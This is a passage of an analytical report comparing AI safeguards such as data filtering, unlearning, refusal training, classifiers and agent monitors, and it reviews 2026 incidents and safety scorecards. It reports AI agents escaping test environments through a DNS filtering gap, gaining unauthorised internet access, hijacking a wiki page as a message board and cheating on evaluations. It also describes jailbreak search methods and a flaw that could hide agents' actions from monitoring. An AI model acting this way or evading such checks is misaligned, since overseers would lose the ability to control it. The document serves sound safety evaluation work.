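The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), summarises much of this research in a table of 17 technical safeguards. The table has three groups: techniques for developing safer models, monitoring and control during deployment, and tools for tracing models and AI-generated content after release. Each entry combines a short verdict with a limitation. Six of the entries bear on the measures tested most often:

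| Safeguard | Verdict | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Data curation | "can be useful", including for open-weight models | Filtering errors; hard to do at scale |
| Adversarial training | "an effective method" for resisting misuse | Attackers still get through |
| Unlearning | "a targeted way" of removing harmful capabilities | Often easy to undo; may harm other capabilities |
| Content filters | "a very effective way" to reduce accidents and misuse | Extra computing; vulnerable to some attacks |
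| Chain-of-thought monitors | "an effective way" to spot flaws in a model's reasoning | Can be unreliable |
| Sandboxing | "an effective way" to limit the harm an agent can do | Stops the agent from doing some useful tasks |

The table summarizes research in ordinary words, without scores, and its rows are not in order of strength. Only content filters are called "very effective", which doesn't necessarily make them the strongest safeguard, because Bengio and colleagues don't define the adjectives and the verdicts refer to different jobs. For example, a chain-of-thought monitor, which reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, can be an effective way to understand a flaw without preventing any harm. The same chapter lists limited evidence about how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers. Ranking the safeguards requires going back to the experiments.

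### Filtering the training data

The best-known test of data filtering is still the one by O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining. The test is persuasive mainly because the team trained models with the same architecture on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filter. Any difference between the models therefore comes from the filtering.

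Measuring what the models knew was harder. The public biology test has four options per question, so guessing should give 25%, but always choosing the longest answer gave 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a test of 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

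The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful content. When the team only asked the models questions, before any retraining, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the other test. A clear difference appeared only once the team began to retrain the models.

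In one extension, the researchers expected that teaching a model false biology would protect it better than leaving the subject out. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the altered versions to the training text. This brought no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

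Maiwald and colleagues based their low estimate of the cost of undoing this filter on how long the attacks took. Four retraining runs took about 17 hours in total on two high-end processors, so one full run takes close to 10 processor-hours, or about $50 at $5 per processor-hour.

Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter worked better on larger models. Undoing it also took more computing time on larger models. The two smallest had recovered by the first check, while the largest needed 12 to 20 hours on one processor. The effect varied widely between viral families. Retroviruses alone accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's loss in modelling viral proteins, while the models lost almost none of their ability to predict the effects of mutations in the family that includes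 influenza. A single rating for "filtering out viruses" would therefore badly overstate the protection against influenza.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford) compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents as ways to keep medical knowledge out of models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. It measured each filter's effect by how much less compute an unfiltered model needed to do equally well on medical text. For the largest model, the unfiltered equivalent needed about 1/30 of the compute when whole documents were removed and less than 1/7,000 when individual tokens were removed. These figures measure how much ability the filter removes, and the advantage shrinks a good deal when someone tries to restore that ability.

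Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found data filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. They suspect that the details of implementation matter, but can't compare them precisely because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. They list simple tendencies, such as toxicity, and very narrow scientific topics among the targets for which filtering has not given durable protection.

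### Unlearning

Unlearning, the attempt to delete knowledge after pre-training, has a poor record. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the technical supplement to the first *International AI Safety Report*, cites several studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed the unlearning.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an older and more drastic result from 2024, in which Łucki and colleagues restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities with as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazard. Newer unlearning methods may do better. The fact that the examples were unrelated matters more than how few there were, because the main obstacle to undoing a data filter is finding suitable dangerous documents, and an attacker who can use any text doesn't have that problem.

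The survey also suggests that this may happen because one common unlearning method leaves the model's parameters at the bottom of a narrow dip, where a small change in almost any direction is enough to undo the training. Some researchers now look for wider dips by training the model to withstand the worst small change they can find.

Rathi and Radford made the fairest comparison of filtering and unlearning, because they tested both on the same family of models. They applied RMU, a leading unlearning method that turns a model's internal processing of a subject into noise, and then fine-tuned every model on medical text until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the RMU model, while the model trained with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many.

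That second figure is surprisingly small compared with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found for filtering whole documents over post-training defences. The two experiments differed in subject, model size and post-training method, so either figure could be the exception. Filtering worked better in both, but the results don't establish how much better it is in general.

Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at medical text than the filtered models, so a test at that point would have ranked unlearning first. During fine-tuning, its medical ability returned almost immediately, while the filtered models recovered gradually. *REBEL* (2026) describes a similar false impression of forgetting without any fine-tuning. Its method evolves prompts over many rounds, and these prompts recovered knowledge that standard tests of forgetting had missed.

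### Refusal and adversarial training

Adversarial training builds on refusal training. Developers collect attacks that get past a model's refusals and train the model to resist them. The second *Key Update* describes steady improvements in such methods during 2025, but attackers keep finding new ways to get past them.

The best figures are for prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to make a model ignore its safeguards. In developers' reports on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, the success rate of these attacks fell slightly over time, but an attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. In a separate exercise, researchers collected more than 60,000 successful attacks from a crowd of testers. Successful attacks are therefore plentiful, but the count is little help in estimating how often a typical attempt works.

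The number of jailbreaks testers find can depend heavily on how they search. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares two ways of searching for universal jailbreaks, defined here as tricks that work on more than 75% of requests in at least one field of misuse. One search combined known techniques at random, and the other followed expert advice. On the two susceptible models, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as the random search. Neither search found any on the latest Claude and GPT models, or on their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

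The same tests show that a single grade per model can be misleading. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Grok 4.5 would therefore look like an improvement only to a developer worried about a novice with a biological weapon.

Failing to find a way past a system's safeguards doesn't prove that none exists. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute have found a way past every system they have tested, although the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Results for commercial services also may not be due to refusal training alone. If a content filter is placed in front of the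 model, an outside tester usually can't tell which of the two blocked an answer.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering the training data could make refusal training work better, depending on how they filtered it. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered ordinary questions. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. They think that a model can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which is easier than recognising danger. However, their filtered models were poor at telling one medical speciality from another, so a developer could not easily set different rules for two subjects that it had removed together.

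### Input and output classifiers

The most detailed numbers are for classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the system that Anthropic uses to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers paid outside testers to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

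The first version judged the user's request and the model's answer separately. The second used an "exchange classifier", which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. The third added a classifier that uses little compute to screen all traffic and passes about 10% of it to one that uses more. In the version for real use, the first check is a probe on the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because it reuses what the model has already computed. The probe passes on about 5.5% of the traffic.

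| Version | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

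The newest version clearly costs less and refuses few queries, about one in 2,000 (0.05%), some of which were presumably dangerous. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of traffic and added 23% to the cost of running the model.

The robustness ranking is much less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. If they had found two in the newest version instead of one, its rate would have been 0.010 per 1,000 queries and it would have dropped from first place to third. The test conditions also varied, since the four versions protected three different models and the team revised the questions and the payments to testers before the third test. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the model makes little difference because the classifier largely determines how robust the whole system is.

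None of the paid testers found an attack that got either of the last two versions to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Disguising a request to get it past a classifier can also make the model's answer worse, because the disguise can confuse the model. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of very hard science questions when asked plainly, but 49% and 32.3% when the researchers disguised the exchange in two different ways. A count of successful attacks would treat these two methods as equal, although one leaves the attacker with a much more capable assistant.

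### Monitoring agents

An agent opens files, runs programs and reads web pages, and an attacker may have planted instructions in any of them. A monitor therefore has to judge the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools as well as what the user types.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, report test results for BARBICAN, a gateway their group built to screen traffic between an agent and its tools. On 25,000 test prompts, half of them attacks, it caught 80.67% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 4.16% of the harmless prompts. About four-fifths of the prompts came from the group's own generator, so the gateway might do better or worse on prompts from other sources.

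A wrongful-block rate of 4% can be a serious problem outside the laboratory, where attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then out of a million requests the gateway would catch about 807 of the 1,000 attacks but also block about 41,600 harmless requests. About 98% of its alarms would be false, and staff reviewing them might soon stop paying attention.

The UK AI Security Institute made the opposite choice and accepted more misses in its monitor for agents that cheat in tests of their abilities. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used cheating attempts they had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. They treat its counts as lower bounds. In one case, a set-up error had made a hacking task impossible to solve. The agent wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's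 testing systems, which set off a security alert, but the agent did no damage.

Some monitors read the agent's written reasoning. Bengio and colleagues warn that if a developer trains a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the model can learn to mislead these monitors. A post-training decision can therefore weaken a measure that the developer adds at deployment.

### Removing one measure at a time

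The most direct way to find out what a measure contributes is to switch it off and run the same test again. Researchers call this ablation. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş looked at 19 layered defences against prompt injection and found that the developers of 16 had removed or isolated parts in this way. They then did it to their own gateway:

| Change to the gateway | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
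|---|---|---|
| None | 80.67% | 4.16% |
| Hand-written rules for extra review off | 73.18% | 4.02% |
| Calibration of thresholds off | 74.15% | 3.69% |
| Arbitrator off, its inputs allowed | 75.29% | 4.15% |
| Memory of known attack patterns off | 78.61% | 2.51% |
| Arbitrator always answers "malicious" | 80.77% | 4.16% |

The hand-written rules contribute most to catching attacks, and the memory contributes least. The memory also causes many of the wrongful blocks, so an operator who wants fewer of them might remove it and accept losing two points of detection.

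The arbitrator's measured contribution varied 56-fold depending on how the gateway handled its cases when it was switched off. The arbitrator is a small neural network that decides cases which checks that use less computation have found suspicious but not clear-cut, and 7,453 of the 25,000 prompts reached it. When the researchers switched it off and let those prompts continue as allowed, 674 decisions changed. When they left the cases unresolved, so that the gateway mostly blocked them by default, 135 changed. When they used the gateway's built-in fallback for an unavailable arbitrator, which treats every such case as an attack, 12 changed.

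Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend a second test, in which the measure stays in place but always gives the same answer. Comparing an arbitrator that always answers "malicious" with one that always answers "harmless" shows how many decisions the arbitrator could affect. There were 152 such decisions, and all of them involved attacks, so no arbitrator could have beaten one that always answered "malicious". The real arbitrator did slightly worse, by 12 decisions. Replacing it with a much stronger classifier made almost no difference.

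The arbitrator's position caused this result. Earlier checks sent it almost nothing but attacks, and cautious rules after it blocked most of what it would have cleared. A rater who saw only the first ablation figure might have spent money on a better arbitrator without any benefit.

Ablation also undervalues measures that overlap, because the remaining measure compensates for the one removed. Only one of the 19 defences in the sample came with a full account of what happened to a stage's inputs when its developers switched that stage off. For most of the others, the published contribution of each stage is therefore hard to interpret.

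### Why the results do not form one ranking

Put side by side, the results for the different stages look like this:

| Measure | What the testers counted | Attacker | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Steps of retraining | Has the model's parameters and a ready-made dataset | Research models, 6.9 billion parameters | Withstood up to 10,000 |
| Unlearning | Examples needed to undo it | Has the model's parameters | Various open-weight research models | Fewer than 100 |
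| Adversarial training | Success within ten tries | Sends prompt injections | Major models of 2024 and 2025 | About half |
| Classifiers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Paid testers using a chat interface | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.005 |
| Agent gateway | Share of a fixed set of attacks | None; the prompts were written beforehand | BARBICAN | 80.67% caught |

Most of these units don't convert into one another. The first two rows come closest to sharing a unit, but comparing them is still misleading. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 passages of text per step, so 10,000 steps come to about 160,000 passages, counting repeats. Compared with "fewer than 100 examples" for unlearning, this makes filtering look at least 1,600 times as durable. On identical models, Rathi and Radford found a gap of 1.5 to 13 times. Most of the larger figure probably comes from comparing experiments that had little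 in common.

Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in the newest version of Anthropic's classifiers, but that result can be reported as 0.005 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, one in 1,736 hours of testing by the whole group, or one in 30 hours of work by the person who found it. Readers would probably find the first figure the most reassuring and the last the least.

A fixed set of attacks is the easiest kind of test to repeat, but also the easiest to pass. Cunningham and colleagues tested their best probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier testing, and only about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The people who wrote those attacks were targeting other systems and couldn't adapt to the probe as live testers do, so the 1.4% isn't directly comparable to a result from live testing.

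Test results also depend heavily on how many attempts each attacker gets. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^10). The same measure could therefore be reported as stopping 95% of attacks or as failing against 40% of attackers who make ten attempts.

Giving attackers more tries can also reverse the ranking of two measures. For example, every attacker might have an independent 5% chance per try of beating measure A, while one in ten knows a trick that always beats measure B and the rest can never beat it. With one try, A is stronger, since on average 5% of attackers would beat A and 10% would beat B. With three tries, B is stronger, since about 14% would beat A and still only 10% would beat B.

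| Tries allowed | Attackers who defeat A | Attackers who defeat B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |

A is stronger if the attacker has one try, and B is stronger from the third try on. Real attackers probably fall between the two patterns. They learn from failure, so later attempts are more likely to work than the simple formula implies, but some attackers never succeed. The developers' figure of about half in ten tries would mean 6.7% per try if the tries were independent, but one published rate isn't enough to tell whether they were.

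The calculation also shows how a measure at one stage can change the effect of a measure at another. If a developer closes an account after three flagged attempts, and the attacker can't easily open another, measure A lets 14% of attackers through instead of 40%. The account rule causes that reduction, but a test of measure A alone would not include the rule.

### What a fair comparison would need

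A fair test would start with one model and one threat scenario, and add each measure to that model separately. The attackers would have the same skills, time, money, and number of tries, and could adapt to the measure they faced. The outcome would have to be one that any measure could affect. For the novice seeking a weapon, it might be the share of attackers who get a complete and correct answer within 40 hours.

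The measures would also have to interfere equally with ordinary use. Otherwise a classifier could score better just because its threshold was stricter. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers after adjusting each to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Measures from different stages could be matched in the same way, though a data filter would need a different limit, because it interferes by removing knowledge from the model rather than by refusing requests.

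Comparing strong measures also takes a lot of testing. If two classifiers had true rates of 0.005 and 0.010 vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries, telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take several million queries on each, by a rough calculation. Weaker measures would need far fewer because they fail more often.

Data filtering is the expensive part of any such comparison, because the team has to pre-train the model twice, once with the filter and once without. O'Brien and colleagues have done this and published the models. They also tested filtering alone, circuit breaking alone, both together and neither, which is the closest thing so far to a fair comparison of two stages. The combination held up best across the attacks they tried, except for one that defeated every defense. For instance, filtering alone was somewhat less effective when the prompt included worked examples, and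 adding circuit breaking corrected this weakness.

Another team could put an output classifier in front of the same models and let testers attack them through a chat window. This would test data selection, post-training and deployment measures in one experiment, without the team paying for pre-training. However, O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model answered half of the public biology questions correctly, and a measure that protects a model of that ability might not protect one that can outperform virologists.

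## What incidents and deployed systems reveal

Controlled tests usually assume that a measure is switched on and correctly configured, and that people will respond to any alerts it raises. Once a system is in use, however, someone may misconfigure a network, filter only some of the traffic or leave an alert unanswered. Incidents can expose such failures, and repeated tests of released products show whether protection is improving in commercial services. Both kinds of evidence are scarce, and incident counts are a poor guide to a measure's strength.

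### Why so few failures are on record

Outsiders mostly depend on what developers look for and choose to disclose. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for health statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI also waited weeks to disclose that a model had taken over a wiki page and used it as a message board for AI agents, as TechRadar reported in *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*.

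Developers may not know about their own incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The search covered more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI's own review led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company that searches its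 logs thoroughly can therefore appear to have more failures than one that doesn't.

Prevented harm is even harder to count. When a content filter blocks a question about a pathogen, the log records the block but not whether the user was a student, a tester or someone who would have built a weapon.

### What an incident database can measure

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI systems. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, sorted all 874 incidents then in the database by safety concern. Two researchers independently gave each incident one or more labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team also asked 86 people who build software on existing models to rate each concern's importance from 1 to 5.

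| Concern | Importance to developers | Incidents | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 4.27 | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 242 | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 4.56 | 66 | 7.6% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 4.55 | 18 | 2% |
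| Pre-training data | 4.52 | 4 | 0.5% |

The three concerns that developers rated most important are all among the four with the fewest incidents. The database probably explains much of this pattern, though developers may also be worrying about the wrong things, or their worry may have led them to prevent failures involving data. Gao and colleagues point out that the database reflects what users see. Someone who gets a biased answer can report it but usually can't tell whether the pre-training data caused it. The low count for pre-training data is therefore no evidence that data filtering works, or that developers don't need it.

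Even a complete incident database would not show how many systems had a given measure and caused no incident. Suppose 1,000 chatbots are in use, 950 with a content filter and 50 without, and the database holds 90 incidents from the filtered chatbots and 10 from the others. There were 9.5 incidents per 100 filtered chatbots and 20 per 100 unfiltered ones, but the database alone could make filters look ineffective, because 90% of its incidents came from filtered chatbots. Comparing the rates could also mislead, because companies that install filters may be more careful in other ways.

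### Awareness and practice among downstream developers

Gao and colleagues also examined what these "downstream" developers do about their concerns. Because they start from a model that another company has trained, they can't filter its pre-training data, but they can choose a different model, fine-tune on better data, test the model, and monitor the finished product.

The researchers interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each. In the survey, respondents rated how often they used certain practices, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

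| Stage | Practice | Interviewees who described it, out of 18 | Average survey score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Examining the content of datasets | 3 | Not asked |
| Preparation and choice of model | Reading safety information about the model | 5 | Not asked |
| Preparation and choice of model | Identifying sensitive users and topics | 3 | Not asked |
| Development and testing | Ensuring the quality of data | 9 | 3.25 |
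| Development and testing | Testing the model's safety | 14 | 3.07 |
| After release | Monitoring inputs and outputs | 7 | Not asked |
| After release | Collecting user feedback on safety | 9 | 2.86 |

The gap between awareness and practice seems widest during preparation. In the survey, 96% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check the content of pre-training data. Only three interviewees described examining datasets, while eight said they relied on other companies to follow safety practices. However, the survey included a practice only if at least half of the interviewees had mentioned it, so it left out the practices from this stage. Interviewees may also have read a model's documentation without mentioning it.

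Missing information may also explain some of the gap. Poor documentation of models and datasets tied with staff shortages as the most widely felt difficulty, each scoring 4.26 out of 5. A developer can't examine training data that the supplier has not described.

During development, most interviewees tested for safety, but some did far more than others. One picked a few questions at random and looked at the answers. Another scored outputs automatically and sent the worst ones to human reviewers. A yes-or-no question about whether a company tests its models would not distinguish between the two. Survey respondents also tested more often for bad model behaviour (3.22) than for misuse and exploitation (2.94), although malicious use and unintended use each appear in more than a quarter of the incidents.

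Developers did less after release. Collecting user feedback had the lowest score of any practice in the survey, and 12.8% of respondents never did it. About 85% agreed that a lack of benchmarks and monitoring systems was a challenge, and one interviewee said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough."

Gao and colleagues argue that the many failures in the database raise doubts about whether developers' tests are effective. The doubt is reasonable, but the study cannot settle it, because the interviewees did not necessarily build any of the systems in the database. Most of them worked on language software, while the database includes self-driving cars that ran red lights. The study is better evidence that developers apply measures unevenly than that the measures are weak.

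### Government tests of successive models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find universal jailbreaks in released models. They have always found one, but the time needed for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Xander Davies of AISI reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months in a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

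These times vary widely with the type of misuse. Davies reports that on one model, the team needed about 5 hours to get help with a narrow category of biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers have aimed some of their strongest filters at biological and chemical weapons, which probably explains much of the difference. A rating based on the biological result would badly overstate the model's protection against, say, fraud.

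Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Scores on general capability tests explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes resistance to engineering effort, such as separate classifiers around the model and extra training against attacks. These results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much each defense contributed.

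*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also reports that protection varies across companies. FAR.AI independently tested four developers' models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. A buyer or regulator who knew only that "frontier models" had become 40 times harder to jailbreak would have overestimated the protection on two of these four models.

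Expert time is easier to relate to a threat scenario than an attack success rate is. Seven hours of skilled work would put off many novices, but it is less than a day's work for a funded team. The seven hours also cover only finding the jailbreak. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, a novice may be able to copy it in minutes until the developer responds. The testers may also improve with practice, in which case the 40-fold increase understates how much the safeguards improved.

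In December 2026 the institute also reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so longer jailbreak times do not mean that every kind of protection is improving.

### Tracing an incident to the measure that failed

After an incident, an investigator has to work backwards from the harm to the measures. This takes four steps:

1. List the measures that should have prevented or limited the harm, preferably from documents written before the incident.
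2. Establish what happened and when.
3. Decide whether each measure was missing, failed to cover this route, broke down, acted too late or worked.
4. Estimate how much less exposure there would have been if each failed measure had worked.

The list in the first step is often unavailable. Ziosi and colleagues write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so there may be no record of what a measure was supposed to stop.

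OpenAI has published enough detail to trace an incident on 20 September 2026, when an internal research model was working on a search task during training. The model was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. According to 北京商报, it first used its built-in search tool and tried without success to reach search engines directly. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and contacted a public chatbot through it.

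| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Training that penalised escapes | The agent tried to get out anyway |
| Filtering of DNS traffic | A gap let the agent reach the internet |
| Automatic monitoring | It raised an alert within 15 minutes |
| Human response to the alert | Someone acknowledged it 3 minutes later |
| Automatic shutdown | It did not work |
| Manual shutdown | Someone stopped the run about two and a half hours later |

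The filter allowed the escape, but it lasted as long as it did mainly because the automatic shutdown failed. The agent could have had access for about 168 minutes, at most 15 of them before the alert. If OpenAI's monitor had raised the alert within 5 minutes, that would have shortened the access by at most 10 minutes, while a working automatic shutdown would have shortened it by more than two and a half hours.

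OpenAI's written safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet and monitoring detected it, but detection alone did not stop the run.

The incident happened during post-training, but the measures that mattered most were isolation, monitoring and shutdown, which developers usually associate with deployment. A ranking that lists them only under deployment would leave out their role in post-training.

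Similar incidents can have different causes. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match the tools a real attacker would have. The agents therefore did not have to break through a barrier to reach the internet. They had no explicit instructions on how they could use that access, and OpenAI, whose model took part, reports that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. AISI paused its highest-risk tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered the design of the tests.

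北京商报 attributes Anthropic's three incidents to a different cause, incorrectly configured network isolation in tests with outside evaluators. Better DNS filtering would not have corrected the instructions in AISI's test, even though a database might list all these cases under "unauthorised internet activity".

### How a failure changed OpenAI's priorities

OpenAI had already strengthened its defences once that summer, after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It required stronger sandboxes for code written by models and isolated its riskier workloads from the internet. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models used tools. Probes checked every token and passed suspicious cases to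 automated investigators, which needed more computing. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

Under the August statement, staff were also expected to pause an activity if it triggered one of the most serious alerts and they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If that rule applied on 20 September, the run continued for about two hours too long.

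OpenAI had designed the new network controls so that no single compromised component could open a route to the internet. About a month later, a gap in DNS filtering opened such a route. The failure may reflect unfinished work more than bad design, since the company had only begun to introduce some of its stronger requirements.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and, on 25 September, announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models, but not its public products. The company was under pressure from another incident as well as the DNS escape. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

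Before training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI blocked the DNS route at two independent layers and barred live internet access during frontier training. In ISO/IEC's engineering order, removing the connection is closer to inherently safe design, while filtering a live connection is a guard.

OpenAI also had teams of AI agents attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness the agents found: ways out of hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. The agents also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Reuters reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but no new release had included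 it, so most users remained unprotected for months.

Other changes dealt with the response to an escape and the model's own behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though someone or something still has to give the order. OpenAI also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment training. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described fully rigorous safety cases as an aspiration because models become harder to predict as they gain new abilities.

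This case is strong evidence on a few narrow points. One escape disproves the assumption that the model could not reach the internet, and the timeline shows that quick detection did not lead to the model being stopped quickly. The case does not show how often the old filter had worked. It also cannot show which of the new measures reduces risk the most, because OpenAI changed several at once and did not publish a comparison with each one removed.

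A period without incidents afterwards would also be weak evidence. If 100 independent training runs passed without an escape, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% per run, at 95% confidence. That estimate would apply to future runs only if they resembled these, which is doubtful when each new model is more capable.

An incident also draws attention to the measures that failed in it, while other weaknesses may remain hidden. Before the September alert, which makes OpenAI's monitoring look reliable, a pilot review earlier in 2026 by the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal system, Reuters reports. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified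 the fixes.

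## Scorecards of AI companies' safety plans

Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's safeguards, but they can read what the developer has promised to do. Several groups grade companies on these promises, and some also look at test results, news reports and answers to questionnaires. These grades don't show how well a company's safeguards work, because a company can describe a weak safeguard in excellent detail or publish almost nothing about a strong one.

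The promises are mostly in safety frameworks, policies in which companies explain how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, companies pledged to publish these frameworks. Legislators now rely on them too. California, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it.

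### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

The most detailed evaluation, first published in December 2025 and later revised, is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They carried it out at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, and covered the twelve companies that had kept the Seoul pledge. Their 65 criteria come from the work of Campos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, who proposed pairing risk indicators with control indicators. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

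- Risk identification covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and descriptions of how harm could come about.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that trigger action.
- Risk treatment covers the measures themselves and the monitoring of models and measures over time.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

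Each criterion has a checklist and a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 25% for sparse information and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

One researcher gave the initial scores for three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Since no two researchers scored the same criterion independently, the study has no measure of how closely raters agreed. But Stelling and colleagues published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute any of them.

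| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
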